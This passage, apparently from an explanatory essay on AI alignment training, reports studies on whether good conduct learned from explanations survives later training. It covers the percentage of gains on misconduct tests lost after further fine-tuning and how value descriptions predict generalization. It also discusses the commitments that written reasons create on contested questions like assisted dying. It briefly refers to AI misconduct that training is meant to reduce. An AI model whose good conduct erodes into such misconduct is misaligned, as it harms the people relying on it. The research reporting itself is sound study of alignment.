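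Later training can also erase some of what a model has learned from reasons and examples together. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two of the published Qwen models on harmless, unrelated requests. At the worst point, the model trained only on example conversations had lost 88% of its improvement on the misconduct tests, while the one trained on the documents first had lost 39%. The comparison rests on one run, but it suggests that explanations make good conduct more durable, though not permanent. Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to reduce harmful behavior.

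A developer also can't tell from the wording of a value what else training on it will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their support for other values shifted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these shifts, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. Even a carefully argued explanation therefore needs testing on cases its writer didn't have in mind.

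On contested questions, writing down the reasons also commits the developer to more than the verdict does. A developer who labels the doctor question "yes" because adults may decide how they die has also taken a position on the refused transfusion, while one who does so because death can end suffering has not. If the developer leaves the reason out, the model will still have to answer the transfusion question, using whichever rule the training happened to favor.
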